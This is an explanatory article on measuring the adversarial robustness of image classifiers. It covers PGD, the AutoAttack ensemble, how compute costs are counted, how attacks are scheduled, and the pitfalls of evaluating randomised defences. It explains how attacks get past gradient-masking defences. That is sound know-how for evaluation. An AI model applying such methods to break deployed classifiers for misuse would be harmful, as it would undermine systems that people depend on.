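# The compute cost of adversarial attack ensembles and how to schedule them under a budget

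## How a set of attacks measures the robustness of a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers have studied intensively since 2013. Someone who knows the network can make it misclassify a picture by altering the picture slightly, often by too little for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

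Researchers have proposed many defences, mostly new ways of training the network or cleaning up its input, but most of them turned out not to work. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute much of the problem to how hard defences are to test. If a defence has survived only a weak attack, evaluators can't tell whether it works, so they attack the classifier many times and in different ways, which takes more compute.

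An evaluator first has to define what counts as a slight alteration, since an attacker with no limits could substitute a picture of something else. This definition is part of the threat model, which covers everything a defence assumes about the attacker. In the standard evaluations, any wrong answer counts as a success and the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting), so the evaluator only has to specify which altered images are allowed. Usually these are all images $x'$ with $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image, the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed.

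Most evaluations use one of two norms to limit the attacker's changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance over all pixel values, so a big change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues admit that real attackers respect neither limit, but argue that a network that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

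### Projected gradient descent

The best-known attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train robust networks and to test them. It works with the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights $\theta$. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, one step is

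$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The attack begins at the original image or at a random point within $\epsilon$ of it. Each step starts with a forward pass, which runs the network on the current image $x^t$ and gives the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any values that have left the allowed set to it. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, a pixel value of 100 can rise to 108 in four steps, then stays there unless the sign changes.

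Nearly all the compute in an attack step goes to one forward pass and one backward pass. Each pass counts as one query, so a run of 100 steps on one image takes about 200 queries.

PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, so it may end at a local maximum that is not the highest. A restart runs the same attack on the same input from a different starting point. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, and within each run the loss levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find local maxima with much higher loss.

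The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later tested a version of that network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. An improved PGD left 44.75% of the test images correctly classified, and adding three more attacks lowered that only to 44.04%. PGD can fail almost completely on other networks.

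### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test inputs it gets right under every change the threat model allows. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so it is impractical for large ones. Evaluators instead report the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under every attack they tried.

Measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness. When an attack succeeds, it produces an image that the network gets wrong, and anyone can check it. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the attack may have missed one. The surviving points (inputs that no run so far has broken) therefore include all the robust inputs plus an unknown number of misses. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender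 has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that some inputs are safe, but this bound is often far too low.

Extra compute can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it, provided the evaluator adds the new runs to the old ones, because an input that any run has broken still counts as broken. The measured accuracy can rise if the evaluator replaces one attack with another, or if the network behaves randomly and may get the same image wrong once and right the next time.

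A single attack can miss enough adversarial examples to overstate a classifier's robustness by several percentage points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of defended classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks. For eleven of these classifiers, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. PGD alone can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. A convolutional network scores higher than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% against 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%).

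### Four attacks with different weaknesses

One reason for the misses is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. This can happen by accident. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes neither its predictions nor its adversarial examples, but the probability of the true class then rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD cannot move from its current point. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work far better. Earlier, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

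An attack that uses a different loss, or no gradients at all, may get through where PGD does not. That is the idea behind AutoAttack, whose settings are the same for every model. Two of its attacks use targeted runs, each of which pushes the input towards one chosen wrong class. In principle an untargeted attack has the easier job, because any wrong class will do, but in practice nine targeted runs usually break more inputs than five untargeted restarts. The four attacks run in this order:

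1. APGD with cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, going back each time to the best point so far. AutoAttack gives it one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. Targeted APGD uses the same search with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores, $-(z_y - z_t)/(z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2)$, where $z_y$ and $z_t$ are the scores of the true and target classes and $z_{\pi_k}$ is the $k$-th highest score. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong classes there are.
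3. Targeted FAB is a minimum-norm attack, meaning that it looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. As Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe it, each step approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and moves towards that surface while staying close to the original image, at a cost of two forward passes and one backward pass. It too makes nine runs of 100 steps.
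4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it to work from the network's scores alone, so masked gradients do not affect it. It makes one run of up to 5,000 queries, all of them forward passes.

If a defence randomly changes the network or its input on every pass, a single gradient is noisy. Expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), averages the gradient over several random draws. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, so each step takes about 20 times as much compute. They therefore tested one such defence on only 1,000 images.

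### The worst case for each input

Croce and Hein also recorded how each of the four attacks performs alone. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of five of the models they tested, each listed by the first author of its defence. The last model classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the others are CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
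|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry (MNIST) | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

No attack in the table does best on every model. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy of Atzmon's model, the one with badly scaled scores. On Xiao's model, FAB fails on every image, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does best. This pattern is a classic symptom of gradient masking, caused here by a design that makes the network's scores jump abruptly as the input changes.

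The last column is often lower than any of the others, because it takes the worst case for each input: an input counts as broken if any attack in the ensemble breaks it. Write $c_a(x_i) = 1$ if the classifier is still right on input $x_i$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's robust accuracy over $n$ inputs is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a} c_a(x_i).$$

Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6. Measured robust accuracy is 60% with either attack alone but 40% with both, because neither breaks images 7 to 10. On Wang's model, robust accuracy is 31.19% with FAB alone and 29.35% with the ensemble, so on a test set of 10,000 images the other attacks broke 184 that FAB missed. On Carmon's model, the other three attacks together broke only one image that targeted APGD missed.

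Much of AutoAttack's standing comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set fixed perturbation limits, such as $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for CIFAR-10, and run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the model builders' figures. They restrict which kinds of model may enter, and if another attack finds a lower robust accuracy, they publish that figure next to AutoAttack's.

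Some researchers lack the compute for the full procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and attacked a quarter of the test images. It reported accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Weaker attacks would raise the measured accuracy, though the smaller sample could have raised or lowered it.

The full procedure can also overestimate robustness. The paper that introduced Xiao's defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. When the RobustBench team gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. The same fixed settings therefore include three attacks that break only one extra image on Carmon's model, yet they substantially overestimate the robust accuracy of Xiao's.

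In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack is rigid. An evaluator with little compute cannot run a shorter version for a rougher estimate of robustness, and one with plenty cannot use the extra compute to get a tighter estimate. They treat the number of queries as a budget to divide among attacks. An evaluator can also divide it among inputs, since some images are misclassified within a few attack steps and others withstand every attack. The scheduling problem is to decide which attack to run on which input, and for how long, within a limited number of passes.

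## Counting passes, queries and GPU hours

The cost of an evaluation is the number of passes it makes through the network multiplied by the time each pass takes. The number of passes follows almost entirely from the attack settings. For each attack $a$, let $N_a$ be the number of surviving points when the attack starts, $s_a$ the steps in one run, $r_a$ the number of starting points, and $t_a$ the number of target classes (1 if the attack is untargeted). Let $d_a$ be the number of random draws per step (1 unless the network behaves randomly) and $p_a$ the passes per draw. The total is then

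$$C = \sum_a N_a \, s_a \, r_a \, t_a \, d_a \, p_a.$$

Because the factors multiply, settings that look modest can add up to a large bill. AutoAttack's settings give these costs for one image:

| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Targets | Passes per step | Passes per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Targeted APGD | 100 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1,800 |
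| Targeted FAB | 100 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |

An image takes about 9,700 passes if every attack fails on it and about 200 if the first attack succeeds. Square Attack accounts for more than half of the 9,700, although each of its steps uses less compute than a step of any other attack. FAB would use much more compute in its untargeted form, which needs a gradient for every class at every step. Croce and Hein chose the targeted form because its compute per step doesn't depend on the number of classes.

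The formula can also be used to count the passes other attacks need. One of the defences that Croce and Hein re-tested had already been evaluated unusually thoroughly by its developers, who used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. At two passes per step, that is 72,000 passes for each surviving image, over seven times AutoAttack's maximum, and it gave a robust accuracy only 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. Extra compute made much more difference on Xiao's model, the one with jumping scores. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack ten restarts of 10,000 queries each, or up to 100,000 passes per image, the robust accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% (the second figure comes from only 500 images).

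For randomised networks, averaging over 20 draws ($d_a = 20$) increases the number of passes in an APGD run from 200 to 4,000. Croce and Hein also had Square Attack average over 20 forward passes before accepting a change. They cut its steps from 5,000 to 1,000 to save time, but it still uses 20,000 passes per surviving image, four times the usual number.

Reductions multiply in the same way. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shortens its evaluation by using 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the images, which cuts the compute for its APGD runs to about a tenth.

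### What each attack adds

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured these costs with an ablation study, which switches parts of a method on and off to see what each contributes. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU and recorded results after each of its four attacks.

They tested four defended models. Three have no known gradient masking: a WideResNet-28-10 (a large convolutional network), a PreActResNet-18 (a much smaller one) and an XCiT-L12 (a large transformer). The fourth is a ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all, the same defence as Xiao's model. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which masks the gradients.

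The table shows Melis and colleagues' results for the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, without random starting points. Each cell gives the share of images broken so far, the average number of queries per image, and the running time. They do not state the unit of time, but seconds would be plausible for the hardware.

| Attacks run so far | Wide ResNet | Small ResNet | Transformer | k-winners ResNet |
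|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% / 196 / 74 s | 38.8% / 186 / 20 s | 40.3% / 195 / 213 s | 64.3% / 142 / 22 s |
| + Targeted APGD | 32.2% / 1,440 / 556 s | 41.4% / 1,260 / 139 s | 41.8% / 1,262 / 1,392 s | 75.6% / 629 / 193 s |
| + Targeted FAB | 32.2% / 3,290 / 1,258 s | 41.4% / 2,859 / 308 s | 41.9% / 2,848 / 3,110 s | 75.6% / 1,267 / 359 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% / 6,683 / 2,449 s | 41.4% / 5,792 / 548 s | 41.9% / 5,755 / 6,046 s | 86.5% / 1,818 / 672 s |

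The shares of broken images evidently include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. For the wide ResNet, the share is 32.2%, which leaves 67.8%, the robust accuracy that Scionis and colleagues report for what appears to be the same model.

These averages cover all 1,000 images, including those that dropped out early. To recover the cost per survivor, divide each increase in queries by the share of images still unbroken when that attack began. On the wide ResNet:

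- Targeted APGD added 1,244 queries per image and started with 71.4% of the images, so it used about 1,740 per survivor.
- FAB added 1,850 and started with 67.8%, which gives about 2,730.
- Square Attack added 3,393 and also started with 67.8%, which gives about 5,000.

The last two match the formula, apart from a few extra passes that FAB probably needs to set up each run. Targeted APGD uses fewer than 1,800 passes because it skips an image's remaining targets once one succeeds. The small ResNet and the transformer need nearly the same number of passes per survivor, so architecture has little effect on the count.

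On the three models without masking, most of this computation broke no additional images. On the wide ResNet, targeted APGD broke 36 more images for about 1.2 million passes. FAB and Square Attack then used another 5.2 million passes, 78% of the total, and broke none. They also broke none on the small ResNet, and FAB broke one on the transformer. When Melis and colleagues repeated the test on these three models with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, targeted APGD added 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points and the other two attacks added nothing.

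The result was very different for the k-winners ResNet, where Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 images that had survived all the other attacks, lowering the measured robust accuracy from 24.4% to 13.5%. It also used few queries, because few images were left and the attack stops on an image once it has broken it. However, the reported count looks too low. At 5,000 queries each, the 135 images that survived to the end should alone have added 675 queries to the average, but the table shows an increase of only 551. The paper does not explain the difference.

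Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for standard robust models, and that evaluators should keep the full ensemble for when they suspect gradient masking. This saves a lot of compute, but one reason for caution is the sample size. An attack that breaks none of 678 survivors could still break up to about 0.4% of survivors in general (at 95% confidence). That is 0.3 points of robust accuracy, and neighbouring models on the RobustBench leaderboard sometimes differ by less.

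Evaluators may also not suspect masking when it is there. The researchers who proposed the k-winners defence presumably did not suspect it, since they overestimated the defence's robustness by a wide margin. Running Square Attack on a sample of 100 survivors would help, and takes at most 500,000 passes. The attack broke 45% of the survivors on the k-winners ResNet, so 100 would have been plenty to reveal the problem.

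The ablation also covers random starting points and expectation over transformation (EoT). Neither changed any model's final success rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. This is useful evidence about random starts, at least for these models, but weak evidence about EoT. Switching EoT on raised the wide ResNet's total only from 6,683 to 6,690 queries, roughly one extra pass per APGD run, whereas averaging 20 draws at every step would have multiplied the passes in those runs by 20. All four networks also appear to be deterministic from their descriptions, which would leave EoT no randomness to average out.

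### From queries to hours

Two evaluations with equal query counts can take very different amounts of time. In the ablation, the transformer and the small ResNet needed almost the same number of queries per image (5,755 and 5,792), but the transformer took an hour and 41 minutes, eleven times as long as the small ResNet's nine minutes. Dividing the running time by the number of passes gives about 1.05 milliseconds per pass for the transformer, 0.37 for the wide ResNet and 0.09 for the small one. These are averages over batches, since a GPU processes many images at once.

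Network size only partly explains the running times. The k-winners ResNet has 18 layers, like the small ResNet, and needed less than a third as many queries, but it took longer (672 seconds against 548). Selecting the largest values in every layer adds computation, and the GPU may also run less efficiently when too few images are left to fill a batch.

Top leaderboard models take far longer. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, report that on a single NVIDIA Tesla V100, an older GPU, AutoAttack needs about 114.6 hours for the model then ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and 177.0 hours for the second-ranked model.

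The second-place model took 54% longer to evaluate than the first-place model because each pass was slower. It needed slightly fewer passes per image, 7,073 compared with 7,241 (5,810 forward and 1,431 backward) for the first-place model. Over the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, the evaluation times work out to about 5.7 milliseconds per pass for the first-place model and 9.0 for the second.

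Query counts are much more comparable across laboratories than running times are. For what appears to be the same wide ResNet, Melis and colleagues counted 6,683 queries per image, Scionis and colleagues 6,691, and Pan and colleagues 6,660. The first two groups used 1,000 images, while Pan and colleagues' figures appear to cover the whole test set. Running time also depends on the GPU, the batch size and the quality of the code, so it means little without those details. But anyone booking hardware needs an estimate in hours, and the simplest way to get one is to time a few hundred passes on the model and multiply.

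That estimate has to account for the difference between forward and backward passes, which two recent papers on attacks on language models treat differently. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs, individual arithmetic steps) and counts a backward pass as about twice a forward pass. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates that one forward and one backward pass together take about $4ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (pieces of text). A forward pass is usually estimated at $2ND$ operations, which leaves about the same number for the backward pass.

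The lower estimate makes sense for attacks on the input. During training, a backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the values passing through the network, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An attacker doesn't change the weights, so the attack can skip computing their gradients.

A query count adds forward and backward passes together as if they took the same time. The ablation's running times allow a rough check of this for images. Square Attack uses only forward passes, so its running time gives the time per forward pass. APGD uses equal numbers of forward and backward passes, so the time per backward pass can then be worked out from its running time. By this calculation, a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward pass on the wide ResNet and the transformer, and 1.7 times as long on the small ResNet. Counting the passes equally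 is therefore a reasonable approximation for large models and a rougher one for small models.

### How the unit changes a speed-up

Papers that propose faster evaluations measure compute in different units. Melis et al. and Scionis et al. add forward and backward passes together, as does AttackBench, a benchmark that compares individual attacks under a fixed query limit. Pan et al. report the two separately. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts attack steps, so a FAB step with three passes counts the same as a Square Attack step with one.

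The choice can change a speed-up several times over. Suppose an evaluator follows Melis and colleagues' advice and drops FAB and Square Attack for the wide ResNet. Splitting the queries in the ablation by the number of passes each attack makes per step gives these averages per image:

| Unit | All four attacks | Two APGD attacks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 5,346 | 720 | 7.4 |
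| Attack steps | 4,730 | 720 | 6.6 |
| Forward and backward passes added | 6,683 | 1,440 | 4.6 |
| Running time for 1,000 images | 2,449 s | 556 s | 4.4 |
| Backward passes | 1,337 | 720 | 1.9 |

For the same change, the evaluator could truthfully report a speed-up of 7.4 by counting forward passes or 1.9 by counting backward passes. The difference comes mainly from Square Attack, which accounts for 63% of AutoAttack's forward passes on this model and none of its backward passes, so any method that leaves it out saves many forward passes. On this model, adding forward and backward passes together gives the speed-up closest to the one in running time. On the small ResNet, where backward passes are relatively slow, the sum also gives a speed-up of 4.6, but the running time fell by a factor of only 3.9.

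Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) claim a tenfold speed-up over AutoAttack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Their results from nearly 50 models show an average speed-up of 10.4 times in forward passes and 5.4 times in backward passes, so the tenfold claim matches the forward figure. For the first CIFAR-10 model in their results, AutoAttack used 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes, while their method used 4.49 million and 2.20 million. The speed-up for that model was 11.4 times in forward passes, 5.9 times in backward passes and 9.6 times in the two combined.

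Pan and colleagues' Constraint Relaxation Attack, a single attack meant to replace the whole ensemble, shows a wider gap between its forward-pass and backward-pass speed-ups, which average 38.3 and 15.9 over 105 models. On the wide ResNet from the ablation, the speed-ups are 45.2 and 18.4, or 35 when both kinds of pass count equally. Removing Square Attack's share, as Melis and colleagues measured it, from AutoAttack's forward passes lowers the forward speed-up to about 16.5, slightly below the backward one, so Square Attack accounts for the whole gap on this model.

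The speed-up can also be larger in backward passes than in forward passes. One of the weakest models that Liu and colleagues tested has a robust accuracy of only 1.35% under AutoAttack. The earlier attacks leave very few images for Square Attack, so AutoAttack uses only 3.1 million forward passes on this model, against 2.3 million backward passes. Liu and colleagues' method has a speed-up of 1.4 in forward passes and 2.1 in backward passes on the same model.

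## Attacking only the inputs that are not yet broken

AutoAttack made about twelve times as many passes on the first CIFAR-10 model in Liu and colleagues' results as on a weak model with a robust accuracy of 1.35%. The settings were the same, but AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has broken it, so it makes fewer passes on a model whose images are mostly broken early.

Evaluators can save compute by stopping an attack on an image as soon as it succeeds, which skips the remaining steps, restarts and target classes. They can also pass only the images that are not yet broken to the next attack.

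If the network is deterministic and the limit $\epsilon$ is fixed, neither saving changes the measured robust accuracy. The ensemble's score for image $x_i$ is $\min_a c_a(x_i)$, where each $c_a(x_i)$ is 0 or 1. Once one attack produces a 0, the minimum is 0, and the remaining attacks can't change it. Likewise, within a run, if the network misclassifies the image at step 12, the evaluator can store that image as proof and skip steps 13 to 100 without changing the result.

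In practice the figure may still change by an image or two in either direction, because some attacks use random starting points or random patches, and the remaining images may get different random numbers when the batch shrinks.

AutoAttack seems to use the first saving only in part. Scionis and colleagues recorded how many queries it made on 30 models under three norms, with 1,000 images per model. In the six cases where robust accuracy was 0.0%, it made between 183 and 198 queries per image. One APGD run of 100 steps makes about 200 queries, so APGD evidently finishes its run even if it succeeds early.

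Stopping those runs early would save at most about 200 queries per broken image, which is nearly all the queries used on a model with no robustness. In Melis and colleagues' ablation, 32.2% of the images ended up broken for the wide ResNet, so the saving would be at most 64 of the 6,683 queries per image, or just under 1%.

### Robust models cost the most to test

Because AutoAttack drops broken images, its cost depends heavily on how robust the model is. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, Scionis and colleagues counted 195 queries per image for a model with 0.0% robust accuracy and 7,566 for one with 77.1%, about 39 times as many. A straight line through these two points has a slope of $(7{,}566 - 195)/77.1 \approx 95.6$, so

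$$Q \approx 195 + 95.6\,R,$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries per image and $R$ is the robust accuracy in percent. A third model, with a robust accuracy of 58.4%, gives a check. The line predicts 5,778 queries, and the actual count was 5,767.

The slope is close to what the attack settings imply. If a share $r$ of the images survives, at about 9,700 queries each, and the rest break in the first attack, at about 200 each, the average is $9{,}700\,r + 200\,(1 - r) = 200 + 9{,}500\,r$ queries per image. Each additional percentage point of surviving images therefore adds 95 queries to the average.

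The line also works for the other norms and for ImageNet models. Its prediction is within about 3% of the actual count for all 60 combinations of model and norm that Scionis and colleagues list with a robust accuracy above 20%.

The relation is nearly but not exactly linear, because some images break only under the later attacks. On the k-winners ResNet, with a robust accuracy of 13.5%, the line predicts about 1,490 queries per image, but Melis and colleagues counted 1,818. The 109 images that Square Attack broke had already been through the other three attacks, at up to 4,700 queries apiece. A count well above the line therefore suggests that the later attacks broke many of the images.

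The compute an evaluation needs depends on the threat model as well as the network. The model that needed 5,767 queries under the $\ell_2$ limit needed only 1,824 under an $\ell_1$ limit of 12 (the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), because its robust accuracy under the $\ell_1$ limit was 16.5%. Raising $\epsilon$ also lowers robust accuracy, which reduces the compute needed.

Dropping broken images therefore saves the least on robust models, which are the ones people most want to test. Compared with running all four attacks in full on every image, AutoAttack makes 98% fewer queries on the model with no robustness, but only 22% fewer on the model with 77.1% robust accuracy. About 99% of the queries on the latter go to images that no attack breaks. Each additional percentage point of robust accuracy adds nearly a million queries over the CIFAR-10 test set, even if the network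 stays the same size.

### Which attack goes first

The order of the attacks doesn't affect the measured robust accuracy either, since a minimum is the same in any order, but it does affect how much compute the evaluation uses.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 images and two attacks. Attack A takes 200 queries per image and breaks 30% of the images. Attack B takes 1,800 and breaks 32%, including every image that A breaks. Every plan in the table leaves the same 680 images unbroken.

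| Plan | First attack | Second attack | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1,000 × 200 | 700 × 1,800 | 1.46 million |
| B, then A | 1,000 × 1,800 | 680 × 200 | 1.94 million |
| B alone | 1,000 × 1,800 | none | 1.80 million |

A weak attack can be worth running first just to remove the easy images, even if it breaks nothing that a stronger attack would miss. Attack A uses 200,000 queries but breaks 300 images on which attack B would have used 540,000, so running A before B takes 340,000 fewer queries than running B alone.

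To get the general rule, let $p$ be the share of images an attack breaks and $c$ its cost per image. Running A first costs $c_A + (1 - p_A)\,c_B$ per image, and running B first costs $c_B + (1 - p_B)\,c_A$. A should go first when

$$\frac{p_A}{c_A} > \frac{p_B}{c_B},$$

so the attack with the highest success per unit of cost goes first. In the example, A breaks 1.5 images per thousand queries and B breaks 0.18.

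The order matters much less if each attack stops on an image as soon as it succeeds. Suppose B makes nine targeted runs of 200 queries each, and the first run breaks every image that B can break. Then the total is 1.43 million queries with A first and 1.42 million with B first. Most of the extra queries in a bad order go to images that are already broken.

The rule holds for any two attacks, however much they overlap, but it can fail with three or more, because an attack's success rate on the full test set may be a poor predictor of its success rate on the images that survive earlier attacks. Suppose a third attack takes 250 queries and breaks 29% of the images, all of which A also breaks. Its success rate per query is nearly as high as A's, but it breaks none of the images that survive A.

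The remedy is to recalculate each attack's success on the images not yet broken. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* builds its ensembles this way, each time adding the attack with the largest gain per step given those already chosen.

Even the recalculated rule can miss the order that uses the fewest queries. In one example, an evaluator has ten images and three attacks that each use 100 queries per image. The first attack breaks images 1 to 5, the second breaks 6 to 10, and the third breaks 3 to 8. Under the rule, the third attack runs first because it breaks six images, but the other two are still needed, for a total of 1,000 + 400 + 200 = 1,600 queries. Running the first two attacks instead breaks all ten images in 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 queries, so the third is not needed.

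AutoAttack runs its attacks in order of increasing compute. By the rule for two attacks, Square Attack should come before FAB only if it breaks at least 1.85 times as many of the remaining images. It easily meets that threshold on the k-winners ResNet, where FAB broke none. Swapping the two would have left FAB with 109 fewer images to attack and reduced the average over the whole test set by about 290 queries per image, or 16%. On the three models without gradient masking, the swap would have made almost no difference, since the two attacks together broke at most one image.

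The order also affects how strong each attack looks, because the first attack to break an image gets the credit. FAB broke no additional images on the wide ResNet after the two APGD attacks had run, but it did nearly as well as targeted APGD when Croce and Hein ran each attack alone on Carmon's model. To compare attacks fairly, an evaluator has to run each of them on every image and give up the compute saved by skipping broken ones.

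### When one mistake is not enough

All of this assumes that a network which misclassifies a stored image will misclassify it again, but a randomised network may not. If a network classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which is 37% for $p = 0.99$ and $N = 100$. An evaluator who checks the image after each of 100 attack steps and counts any mistake as a success would have a 63% chance of recording it as broken, even if the attack did nothing.

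In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the predictions. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. Accuracy fell as the attacker got more tries at the same image, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed constant in a version that used the same noise every time.

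Lucas and colleagues regard this as a real weakness, since some attackers can submit the same image again and again. For those attackers one mistake is enough, and the evaluator should say how many tries the threat model allows. Most evaluations of randomised defences instead try to measure how often the network gets the attacked image right on a fresh draw. For that purpose, judging success on a single draw can cause errors in both directions:

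- The measured robust accuracy is too low if the evaluator counts every image that the network has misclassified once.
- It is too high if the evaluator drops an image after one lucky success and later classifies the stored version afresh. The network often gets that version right, and a longer search might have found one that it usually gets wrong.

Croce and Hein partly avoided these errors. For each image, they used the attack that did best on average over five runs. They also left out FAB, which stops at or very near the boundary between two classes, where a small random variation can undo the attack. An image saved as soon as an attack first succeeds may have the same problem.

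AutoAttack's published code used a less strict test, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). It accepted an altered image as adversarial if the network misclassified it once. Purification defences use a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. A diffusion model, for example, adds random noise and then removes it step by step, so the result differs from pass to pass. The paper proposes classifying each candidate 20 times and keeping the one the network classifies correctly least often.

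The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of three purification defences on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The last column is for a simpler PGD attack with 20 steps and 10 draws per gradient.

| Defence | AutoAttack, original code | AutoAttack, 20 checks | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 57.81 | 46.88 | 48.63 |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 50.20 | 40.62 | 44.73 |

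The change lowers the measured accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and by 1 to 6 points under an $\ell_2$ limit. With the original code, AutoAttack did worse than PGD on all three defences, so the higher figures came from a faulty evaluation. The extra checks take 20 forward passes per candidate, which is negligible next to the 4,000 passes of one APGD run on a randomised network.

Better checking cannot make up for a weak attack, though. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Under AutoAttack's version for randomised models, accuracy was 83.83% if any mistake during the attack counted. When the network classified the final images again, accuracy was 88.62%, barely below the 89.04% it reached without an attack. The paper's own attack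 reduced accuracy to 6.34%.

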